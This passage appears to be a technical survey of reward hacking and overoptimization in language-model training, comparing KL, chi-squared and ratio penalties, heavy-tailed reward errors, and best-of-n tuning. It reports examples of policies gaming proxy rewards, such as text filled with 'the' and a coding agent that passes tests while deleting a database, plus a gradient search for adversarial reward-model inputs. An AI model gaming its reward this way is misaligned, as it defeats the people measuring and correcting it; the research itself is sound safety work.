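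The trainer does need to know that the reference model's average harm would still be acceptably low if multiplied by n. If one response in a million were catastrophic, even n = 100 could be too high. Probability ratios also multiply across a sequence of actions. An agent that doubles the probability of each of ten actions makes the whole sequence 1,024 times as likely, so the cap has to apply to the whole sequence.

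### A guarantee from correlation

Capping the ratio protects against harm but doesn't show that optimizing the proxy helps. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a lower bound on the true gain from the chi-squared divergence and the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. They call a reward a proxy only if that correlation is positive, and they define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. Training on the negative of the true reward is therefore not reward hacking, because that reward correlates negatively with the true reward and so isn't a proxy.

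Let ρ be the correlation, and let G and G* be the gains in proxy and true reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the reference model. In this notation, their Theorem 5.1 is

$$G^* \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

To prove it, we standardize both rewards and subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference model, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average under the policy can't exceed its standard deviation under the reference model times √χ². That average is G − ρG*, and rearranging gives the theorem.

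Take a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy rewards. For best-of-n, the theorem gives these values:

| n | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.33 | 1.29 | 3.27 | 7.26 | 15.3 |
| Guaranteed true gain | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.19 | −0.34 |

The guaranteed gain rises and then falls, like the measured curves, but it is only a lower bound on the actual gain. If both rewards were jointly normal, best-of-32 would gain 1.66 standard deviations of true reward. At n = 60,000, the chi-squared bound allows a loss of about 125 standard deviations, so it is too loose to be useful there. The KL limit of σ√(2K) allows a loss of only 4.5σ at the same n, but it requires an assumption about the tails of the true reward, while the chi-squared theorem requires only finite variances.

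Laidlaw and colleagues show that the largest guarantee possible at a given divergence shrinks as the correlation falls, despite the factor 1/ρ, because the gain in proxy reward can never exceed √χ². With χ² = 1, this guarantee is 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.27 for 0.5. They also construct cases, for any correlation, where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. In these cases, a trainer who maximizes the lower bound will stay at the reference policy, which avoids reward hacking but gives up the improvement.

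The correlation is easier to estimate than the proxy's worst error, because people can rate a sample of the reference model's responses. A reward model's test error also gives an estimate. For example, if the model's mean squared error on those responses is at most 0.2 times the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.8.

But a few thousand ratings would probably miss a disastrous response that occurs once in a million samples, just as they would when a trainer estimates σ. If that response does harm equal to 1,000 standard deviations of ordinary true reward, and the proxy ignores the harm, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.57, but the estimate from the ratings would still be 0.8.

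### Why occupancy matters over long horizons

A chatbot's response can count as a single action, but an agent acts many times, and its early actions affect which states it reaches later. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps given less weight. The usual KL penalty compares two policies' choices within each state but doesn't directly compare how often they reach that state.

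Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action choices can fail however the divergence is defined. A simplified version of their example has a good state and a bad state, and the agent can never leave the bad one. Nearly every run begins in the good state. At each step there, the reference policy moves to the bad state with probability 1%, and the new policy with probability 2%. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the reference policy spends half of its weighted time in the good state and the new policy spends a third. Yet the KL divergence between their action choices in the good state is 0.0039 nats.

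If the run is ten times longer, with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount of 0.999, the divergence in the good state falls to 0.00039 nats, but the share of time spent there still drops from a half to a third. A long enough run can make the measured divergence arbitrarily small. Replacing KL with chi-squared at the level of actions doesn't help, because the proof covers both.

Averaging over steps causes part of the problem. The action divergence, summed over the run with the same discounting, is about 0.13 nats in both versions. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures is about 0.06 nats, and it cannot exceed that discounted total. A cap on the total, which Cohen and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would therefore limit the change in occupancy. But a small change in occupancy doesn't guarantee a small total, so the cap may also forbid changes that hardly affect where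 the agent ends up.

When a chatbot answers a single prompt, the divergence between occupancy measures equals the divergence between response distributions, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. The two KL penalties still agree if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. That argument doesn't hold when an agent's environment responds unpredictably or when different actions lead to the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expect the choice of penalty to matter for models trained on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

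A trainer usually can't calculate occupancy measures directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The chi-squared penalty depends on the ratio itself, so small errors in the logarithm can become large ones. They clip the penalty and, when estimating the overall divergence, ignore the most extreme 1% of values at each end. Training crashed without the clipping. The penalty used in training is therefore weaker on extreme ratios than the one in the theorem, and those ratios are the reason to prefer chi-squared.

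### What the penalties did in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In the glucose simulator, a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the traffic simulator, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Without a penalty, the controlled car stops on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it so that motorway traffic can go faster. Two of the other environments are a pandemic simulator and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes.

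The fifth environment is ordinary training against a learned reward, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy has 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model has 70 million, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the true reward. These are the median true rewards over five runs, at the best coefficient for each penalty (higher is better, and the glucose and traffic figures are in thousands):

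| Policy | RLHF | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | – | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | – | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |

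In RLHF, using a penalty mattered far more than choosing between chi-squared and KL. The medians for the two penalties differed by 0.13, while either penalty beat training without one by more than 7.6. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, about twice the difference between the medians.

In the glucose experiment, moving the penalty from actions to occupancy improved the score much more than replacing KL with chi-squared. With either divergence, a penalty on actions left the policy slightly worse than the reference. A penalty on occupancy brought the score to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. Training directly on the true reward reached −43.4, so the occupancy penalty achieved about 81% of that improvement over the reference with KL and 86% with chi-squared.

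KL sometimes did better than chi-squared. When the penalty applied to actions, KL did slightly better in the glucose, pandemic and grid-world tests. The best pandemic result with any penalty came from KL applied to the occupancy of states alone, which scored −10.24 against −10.68 for chi-squared. Chi-squared had a large advantage over KL on occupancy only in the grid world.

A better argument for chi-squared in RLHF is that it works over a wider range of coefficients. Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine for each penalty. Chi-squared beat the reference policy at five of them, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL beat it at only two, 0.025 and 0.08. At 0.008, the next lower setting, the KL-penalized policy fell to 12.73. They chose the best coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a trainer can't normally do, so chi-squared is more useful than its small lead at the best setting suggests.

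Chi-squared also looked more reliable when GPT-4o-mini judged the policies' answers against the reference model's. The median win rates were close, at 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. However, one of the five KL runs had clearly exploited the reward and won only 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%. Five runs are too few to settle this, because if each chi-squared run also had a one-in-five chance of failing, all five would still succeed about a third of the time.

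### Chi-squared without a separate reward model

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, start from the limits of preference data. A reward model can be accurate on average over the reference model's responses and still be wrong on the responses the policy favours. If its root-mean-square error under the reference model is s, then by Cauchy-Schwarz again, its average absolute error under the policy is at most s√C, where C = 1 + χ². They call C the coverage coefficient, because it is large when the preference data contain few of the responses the policy favours. With s = 0.1, this bound is 0.2 at C = 4 and about 17 at the χ² of best-of-60,000.

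The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO, replacing the implicit reward λ log w with λ(w + log w), where w is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The added w corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps the formula invertible by giving every response some probability. If the reward model's scores span a range R, the optimal policy can make a response at most 1 + R/λ times as likely as it is under the reference model. Under a KL penalty, the limit is exp(R/λ). When R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 11 for χPO and about 22,000 for the KL penalty.

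The main theorem bounds how far the trained policy's true reward can fall short of any other policy's. With a well-chosen λ, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/N), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient and N is the number of comparisons. Matching a policy with C = 100 to a given accuracy therefore takes about 50 times as much data as matching one with C = 2. The reference model has C = 1, so χPO should never end up much worse than the reference model. By contrast, guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, even if the trainer only wants to match a well-covered one.

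This guarantee assumes that the network can represent the ideal penalized policy, that its implicit rewards are bounded, and that the compared responses come from the reference model. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a single underlying reward and the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. Huang and colleagues prove that no guarantee of this form is possible for more general preferences. The bound also contains a factor of e²ᴿ, which is 7.4 at R = 1 and about 22,000 at R = 5. When people nearly always prefer one response, their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

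The ideal λ depends on the coverage and true reward of policies that the trainer hasn't measured, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose λ from data. They offer a default that doesn't require this knowledge, but the bound on the shortfall then grows with C instead of √C. For a policy with C = 100, the bound is ten times larger.

An example with four possible responses illustrates the advantage over KL. The reference model gives a safe response, which has a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2N), where N is the number of comparisons in the data. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The remaining response is common and worthless. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons. The data then can't show which of the two is good, and the trainer may pick a reward model that swaps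 their rewards.

With N = 1,000 and λ = 0.05, the formulas show DPO giving the bad rare response 96% of the time and χPO giving it 0.5% of the time. A larger λ helps DPO, but it also moves the policy back towards the worthless common response. At its best setting, near λ = 0.145, DPO falls 0.030 short of a policy that always gives the safe response, while χPO at λ = 0.05 falls only 0.003 short.

Best-of-n does equally well on this problem if n is small. With the same faulty reward model, best-of-10 also falls short by 0.003, because it gives the bad response only 0.5% of the time and almost always finds the safe one. But best-of-1,000 gives the bad response 39% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 99% of the time. A ratio cap of n protects against the bad response only while n times that response's reference probability is small.

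### What a stricter measure gives up

A stricter measure limits rare good answers as much as equally rare exploits. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, the caps based on best-of-60,000 allow a policy to give that proof up to 76% of the time under KL, 17% under chi-squared and 6% under the ratio cap. This matters most on hard tasks, where training is supposed to make rare successes common.

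The chi-squared divergence is also harder to measure. Suppose one in 10,000 of the policy's responses is a million times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Those responses add about 100 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.0014 nats to KL. A sample of 1,000 responses would miss them about 90% of the time, and the policy would then seem well within its chi-squared budget. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its procedure guarantees a cap on the ratio.

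Some alternatives to KL are worse, such as total variation distance, which measures only how much probability has moved. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on this distance, the best policy for a flawed reward raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for that reward. This happens even if the reference policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation of that person.

Moving a given amount of probability uses the same amount of a total variation budget wherever the probability goes. An optimizer takes probability from low-scoring actions and gives it to the best-scoring one, however rare that action was under the reference policy. Best-of-2 sampling has a total variation distance of only 0.25, but a cap of 0.25 also lets a policy produce a one-in-a-million exploit a quarter of the time. The cap would even allow an exploit that the reference policy never produces,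 which any finite cap on KL, chi-squared or the probability ratio rules out.

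## Whether reward errors have heavy tails

If a reward's tails are heavier than any exponential, a KL budget does not limit how far the reward can move. The same budget of ten nats can therefore limit the error tightly for one reward model and not at all for another.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of both claims and then test two real reward models. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

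### A large gain for almost no divergence

Let F̄(t) be the probability, under the reference model, that a reward exceeds t. The distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a,

$$e^{at}\,\bar F(t) \to \infty \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

If a reward has a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a high reward falls more slowly than any exponential. A normally distributed reward exceeds its mean by more than ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws, while one that follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, does so about once in 4,800.

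Theorem 1 states that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, some distribution has an average reward above any chosen target and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. To construct it, take rewards that average zero and pick a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, keeping their relative odds, and shrink everything else by a common factor. Rewards above t now occur c/t of the time and average more than t, so the overall average rises by about c or more. The divergence is approximately

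$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

Under a heavy tail, the gain stays at c or above as t grows, but the divergence shrinks to zero because log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t. With an exponential tail, F̄(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm equals t and the divergence settles at c nats. With a normal tail, the divergence grows with t, so aiming for more extreme rewards requires a larger divergence.

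For Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the construction gives these values. The last three rows use a slightly higher probability, which makes the gain grow without limit:

| Threshold t | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 1/t | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Gain in average reward | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| KL divergence in nats | 0.36 | 0.081 | 0.013 | 0.0017 |
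| Probability 1/t^0.8 | 16% | 2.5% | 0.40% | 0.063% |
| Gain in average reward | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| KL divergence in nats | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

At 0.012 nats, a normal reward with the same variance could gain at most 0.27, compared with 9.5 here.

The average reward can keep rising while divergence stays bounded even if the tail doesn't follow a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that carries over to best-of-n. A policy that returns the best of n responses once in every log n answers, and an ordinary response otherwise, has a divergence below one nat for every n. If F̄(t) = exp(−√t), its average reward rises by about 8 for n = 1,000 and by about 15 for n = one million.

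Theorem 3 extends the result from rewards to policies. A language model can reproduce any distribution over complete texts by choosing each token with the right probability, so some policy can produce the reweighted distribution.

### What happens to the true reward

"Catastrophic" here means that the proxy reward rises sharply while the true reward stays where it started, not necessarily that anything terrible happens. If the true reward has light tails, a policy with almost no divergence can hardly change it, because a limit like σ√(2K) applies. Heavy-tailed error removes the assurance that training helps, because no finite scale s then satisfies the guarantee of a true gain. A tiny budget can allow great harm only if the true reward has a heavy lower tail of its own, meaning that rare responses are disastrously bad.

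The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training under a penalty would more likely push both the proxy reward and the divergence up without limit, which might still improve the true reward. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once the proxy reward is very large, a policy gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its other responses good, so they expect the true reward to end up near the reference model's level.

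Kwa and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a one-billion-parameter model with PPO on a deliberately faulty proxy reward. They treated a reward model's score as the "true" reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. The policy first wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the", then text consisting largely of that word, as the proxy reward passed one billion. They don't report the divergence at that point, so the run may have overshot its target.

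### Light tails help only under independence

Under Theorem 2, if rewards are light-tailed, a finite divergence allows only a finite gain, and the gain approaches zero as the divergence does. Under Theorem 4, if the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering λ raises the true reward without limit. The printed theorem omits the independence condition, but the paper's discussion includes it.

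Independence matters because of the factor exp(r/λ) in the exact solution of the penalized problem. With r = r* + e, it splits in two:

$$\exp(r/\lambda) = \exp(r^*/\lambda)\,\exp(e/\lambda).$$

If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect how the true reward is distributed. The policy then does as well as one trained on the true reward with the same λ, although it uses more divergence. Suppose both are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the true reward and 2 for the error. At λ = 1 the true reward rises by 1, at a divergence of 2.5 nats instead of 0.5. (The argument requires the averages of these exponentials to be finite. With exponential tails, that fails once λ is small enough.)

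Real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward eventually fell, which shouldn't happen with independent, light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues think the best explanation is that responses with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. They say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors, or a better search might find heavy tails in open models too.

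Conditions weaker than independence may not ensure that the true reward keeps improving. Suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except on responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and all the tails are light. But nearly all the highest proxy scores come from the noisy middle group, so selecting for them can't push the average true reward much above 1. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, which also means the true reward stops improving, but the limit should be 1, because among responses with noisy scores, those with a higher true reward are more likely to pass a high threshold.

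### Selection instead of a KL penalty

Heavy-tailed error also causes optimizers without a KL penalty to fail. Theorem 5 covers random draws from the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as in a quantilizer. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the reference model's level as the threshold rises. A ratio cap still limits the harm but does not preserve the improvement.

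In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues gave the error half the standard deviation of the true reward, so that ordinary scores were mostly accurate. They applied best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. With normal error, the true reward kept rising as the number of samples grew. With heavy-tailed error from Student's t or lognormal distributions, it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples, a divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats, and then declined.

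El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, independently reached a similar conclusion. With a bounded goal and exponential error, harder selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. With power-law error that has a thicker tail than the goal, harder selection becomes harmful. For this case, they suggest a rule of thumb for safe selection that allows selecting the top 14%, or 1.9 nats, when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal error, their rough condition allows about 25 nats at a correlation of 0.99. A correlation measured on ordinary responses is therefore of little use for setting a safe budget unless the shape of the tail is also known.

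In another constructed case, the error's tail is thickest where the goal's value is lowest. Selection then lowers the goal's value without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and these scores looked approximately normal. This result is more relevant because reference models write text, not random tokens.

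Sixteen thousand samples provide little evidence about responses rarer than one in 16,000, though, and a divergence of 9.7 nats is enough for a policy to produce a response that rare every time. The sequences also began with five random tokens instead of a user's request, and the shape of the tail may vary between prompts.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses toxicity scores to show that tail estimates can be unreliable. Zhou estimated the tail index, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails with a hard upper limit. Adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 outputs per condition, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. Toxicity probabilities from four models gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would suggest very heavy tails, but converting the probabilities to log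 odds lowered the indices to between −0.18 and 0.

Zhou's examples are of heavy tails detected where there are none, whereas the worry about Starling is that the measurements missed a heavy tail. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a tail distribution or check whether their estimates were stable. Even a reliable index of zero wouldn't rule out a heavy tail, because lognormal rewards have an index of zero and are heavy-tailed by the definition in Theorem 1.

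Kwa and colleagues also measured rewards and inferred the errors from them. They argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests light-tailed error, because heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed reward only if two heavy tails cancelled out. But they can cancel if the reward model gives an ordinary score to a disastrous response, which makes the error enormous. Training doesn't particularly favor such responses, but they can't be detected from the score distribution either.

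### An adversarial input far outside the budget

To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method from research on attacking language models that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. They ran it for 1,000 iterations to find 133-token sequences that Starling scores highly. The search closely resembles an attack on an image classifier, except that the target is the reward model, and it directly tests whether such attacks matter under a divergence budget.

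The best sequence scored 2.24, but its log probability under Llama was −1,339.7, or about one in 24,000 for each token. A policy that used it in 1% of its responses and otherwise copied Llama would have a divergence of

$$0.01 \times (1339.7 + \log 0.01) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}.$$

The paper reports that this raises the average reward by 0.0257, but its printed calculation, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. Changing the minus to a plus gives 0.0257, so Llama's average reward was probably −0.3329 and the paper omitted the negative sign.

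Either gain is tiny. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could draw only from the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would raise a normally distributed reward by nearly five standard deviations. A policy could use the adversarial sequence in only about 0.75% of its responses on a budget of ten nats. Under a penalty with λ = 0.1, the sequence would have to score about 134 points above average to be worth using every time, but it scored only about 2.6 points above.

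A divergence budget does better here than the image analogy suggests. An attacker can ruin an undefended classifier's accuracy with changes of 1/255, while the highest-reward input found for Starling was over a thousand nats away. But the search maximized reward without trying to keep the text likely, so it tended towards gibberish, to which any language model would assign low probability. A fluent exploit could need far fewer nats. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment needed no more than 20.

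Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a different vocabulary, and passed the policy's token numbers to it without translating them. Text that was ordinary for the policy therefore reached the reward model as nonsense, so a KL penalty no longer discouraged the policy from sending it nonsense. Under that penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier right tail than a normal distribution has. The target reward kept rising with divergence, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

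Rényi penalties, a family related to chi-squared that penalizes large probability ratios more than KL does, thinned the tail and prevented the decline. However, all the runs used the same coefficient, and Rényi divergences of the orders tested are never smaller than KL, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. The evidence for the heavier tail is also weak, because an exponential tail is light but would still exceed the normal benchmark. Zhang and colleagues say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

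### Clipped and bounded rewards

A trainer can rule out the construction in Theorem 1 by capping the proxy reward. If the reward can't exceed 10, neither can the threshold t, so only the first column of the table for the Student's t-distribution example applies. In that column, a gain of about 1 takes 0.36 nats, and raising t to reduce that number is no longer possible. Strictly speaking, every language model with a length limit already has bounded rewards, because it can produce only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

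Clipping the reward can itself distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If the trainer clips the reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Bounded rewards don't prevent overoptimization either. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled proxy rewards to between 0 and 1 and applied best-of-n to mathematics and multiple-choice questions whose answers a program could check. With four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy typically rose and then fell as n grew to 1,024. They also found tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Their estimates therefore don't show whether errors are heavy-tailed in the sense of Theorem 1.

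The same limit applies to a model that grades answers from 1 to 10, or a test suite that returns pass or fail. No response can earn an enormous score, but the error can still be enormous because the true reward may have no lower bound. A coding agent that passes every test and deletes a customer's database gets the same reward as one that only passes the tests.

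## Whether a safe budget can be set in advance

In experiments where a gold model scores every policy, researchers can see where true reward peaks. A trainer who relies on human judgments usually can't, but a budget offers protection only if the trainer can choose it before the policy gets worse. The trainer does know beforehand how much preference data went into the reward model.

### What the amount of data can support

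In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ask how the budget should depend on M, the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a possible answer with probability p. A larger p means that comparisons collected for one prompt are more useful for others. For every policy that stays within K nats and learns about rewards only from the M comparisons, they prove

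$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Only the limit in K supports the safeguard view. The limit in M comes from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which can answer a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so its expected reward is only average. At best, the policy's response is the best of about 2pM normal draws, and the formula bounds that draw's expected reward.

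Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that achieve a gain of the same order, so the achievable gain grows like the square root of min(log M, K). They advise trainers to let K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

With p = 1, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats, and 300,000 support about 12.6. This 500-fold increase in data raises the ideal gain by only about 40%, from 3.6σ to 5.0σ.

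These budgets are rough. The upper bound on the gain stops rising at log(1 + 2pM), while the constructed example is guaranteed to improve only up to log(p√(2M)). For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, these values are 13.3 and 6.7 nats. The theory also gives no way to measure p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized quantity. Each tenfold reduction in p lowers the budget by 2.3 nats. If p were one in a thousand, the budget for 300,000 comparisons would be only 5.7 nats.

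### A fit to the height of the peak

The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, all built on Qwen3, a family of open language models. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

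For the smallest proxies, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for a formula linear in √M and 57% for one linear in M. The √(log M) formula also explained 97% of the variation for the largest proxies and 95% for small proxies trained on noisy labels.

For the smallest proxies, a formula linear in log M fit almost as well as the square-root formula, with an R-squared of 0.990 against 0.992. With noisy labels it fit slightly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is nearly linear in log M, departing from a straight line by at most about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The evidence is therefore strong that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker for the exact formula.

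These fits predict the peak's height but not the divergence at which it occurs, which is the bigger gap for a trainer choosing K. The experiment also couldn't reach the largest recommended budgets, because best-of-8,192 corresponds to only 8.0 nats. Aouad and colleagues got similar fits with the exact solution of the penalized problem, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses per prompt. Reweighting 8,192 equally likely responses can't produce a divergence above 9.0 nats. They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, and they name that and human preferences as the next tests.

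### Levelling off and falling

True reward never falls in this theory. It levels off once the data run out, because the proxy is calibrated: its score for each response is the average true reward that the comparisons justify,

$$\hat r(y) = \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(y) \mid \text{comparisons}\,].$$

If the proxy's scores are calibrated and a policy uses no information about rewards beyond the comparisons, its expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward. A larger budget can't lower the best attainable expected proxy reward, so it can't lower the expected true reward of the policy that attains it. When comparisons are scarce, calibrated scores stay close to the average, so the gain from a larger budget is small.

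Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an uncalibrated proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to familiar responses and 3 to strange ones. A familiar response with a score of 3 has an expected true reward of 2.4. A strange response with a score of 8 has an expected true reward of only 0.8, because most of that score is probably noise. A calibrated proxy would score them 2.4 and 0.8 and rank the familiar response first, whereas the uncalibrated proxy ranks the strange one first. Drawing more samples turns up more strange responses with high scores.

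A measured fall in true reward therefore points to miscalibration, since scarce data alone can't explain it. More data may still help by leaving fewer responses unfamiliar. Even with a perfect proxy, divergence beyond log(pM) isn't useful. With an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons, true reward could peak at a much lower divergence, so a trainer shouldn't treat log(pM) as a safe budget.

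### Finding the peak with a sample of true rewards

If a trainer can get some true ratings, the simplest approach is to look directly for the peak in true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. The algorithm takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores and calculates the number of draws, n, beyond which the average true reward stops rising.

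The calculation uses the rank u of each response under the proxy, whose density under best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The slope of average true reward as n grows is

$$\mathbb{E}_n\!\left[r^*\left(\tfrac{1}{n}+\log u\right)\right] = \mathrm{Cov}_n(r^*, \log u),$$

where the average runs over the responses that best-of-n selects. The two sides are equal because log u averages −1/n. At the peak the covariance is zero, so among the selected responses a higher proxy rank no longer goes with a higher true reward.

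Suppose the true reward equals u, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless. Expected true reward then peaks at n = 9 or 10. If only the top 0.1% are worthless, the peak moves to n = 31. A sample of 300 ratings would contain about three worthless responses in the first case but probably none in the second, so the trainer would see no peak. HedgeTune therefore needs many ratings in the region where the proxy is most likely to be wrong.

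HedgeTune can have more than one peak or trough to find even when the true reward is bounded, contrary to what Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses ranked by the proxy between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward rises from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.24 at n = 2, drops below 0.04 at n = 10, and passes 0.6 at n = 1,000. Their conclusion does hold if true reward rises and then falls just once as proxy rank increases, which is plausible, but a trainer would have to check it.

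HedgeTune can also set the temperature in soft best-of-n, which sometimes returns a lower-scoring response. In one test, the researchers made a proxy wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, the tuned version achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. With trained proxies, tuning n or the temperature reached the peak and avoided the decline. Tuning doesn't move the peak, because it leaves the reward model unchanged.

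A temperature that works for one type of scoring error may not work for another. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft best-of-n on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With n = 75, no single temperature gave both the most tasks completed safely and the fewest violations under every type of scoring error.

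Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n gets worse beyond some critical n, and propose a selection rule that uses a chi-squared penalty and doesn't get worse as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rule's accuracy held steady as the number of samples grew, while best-of-n's declined. The trainer still has to choose the penalty's coefficient instead of n.

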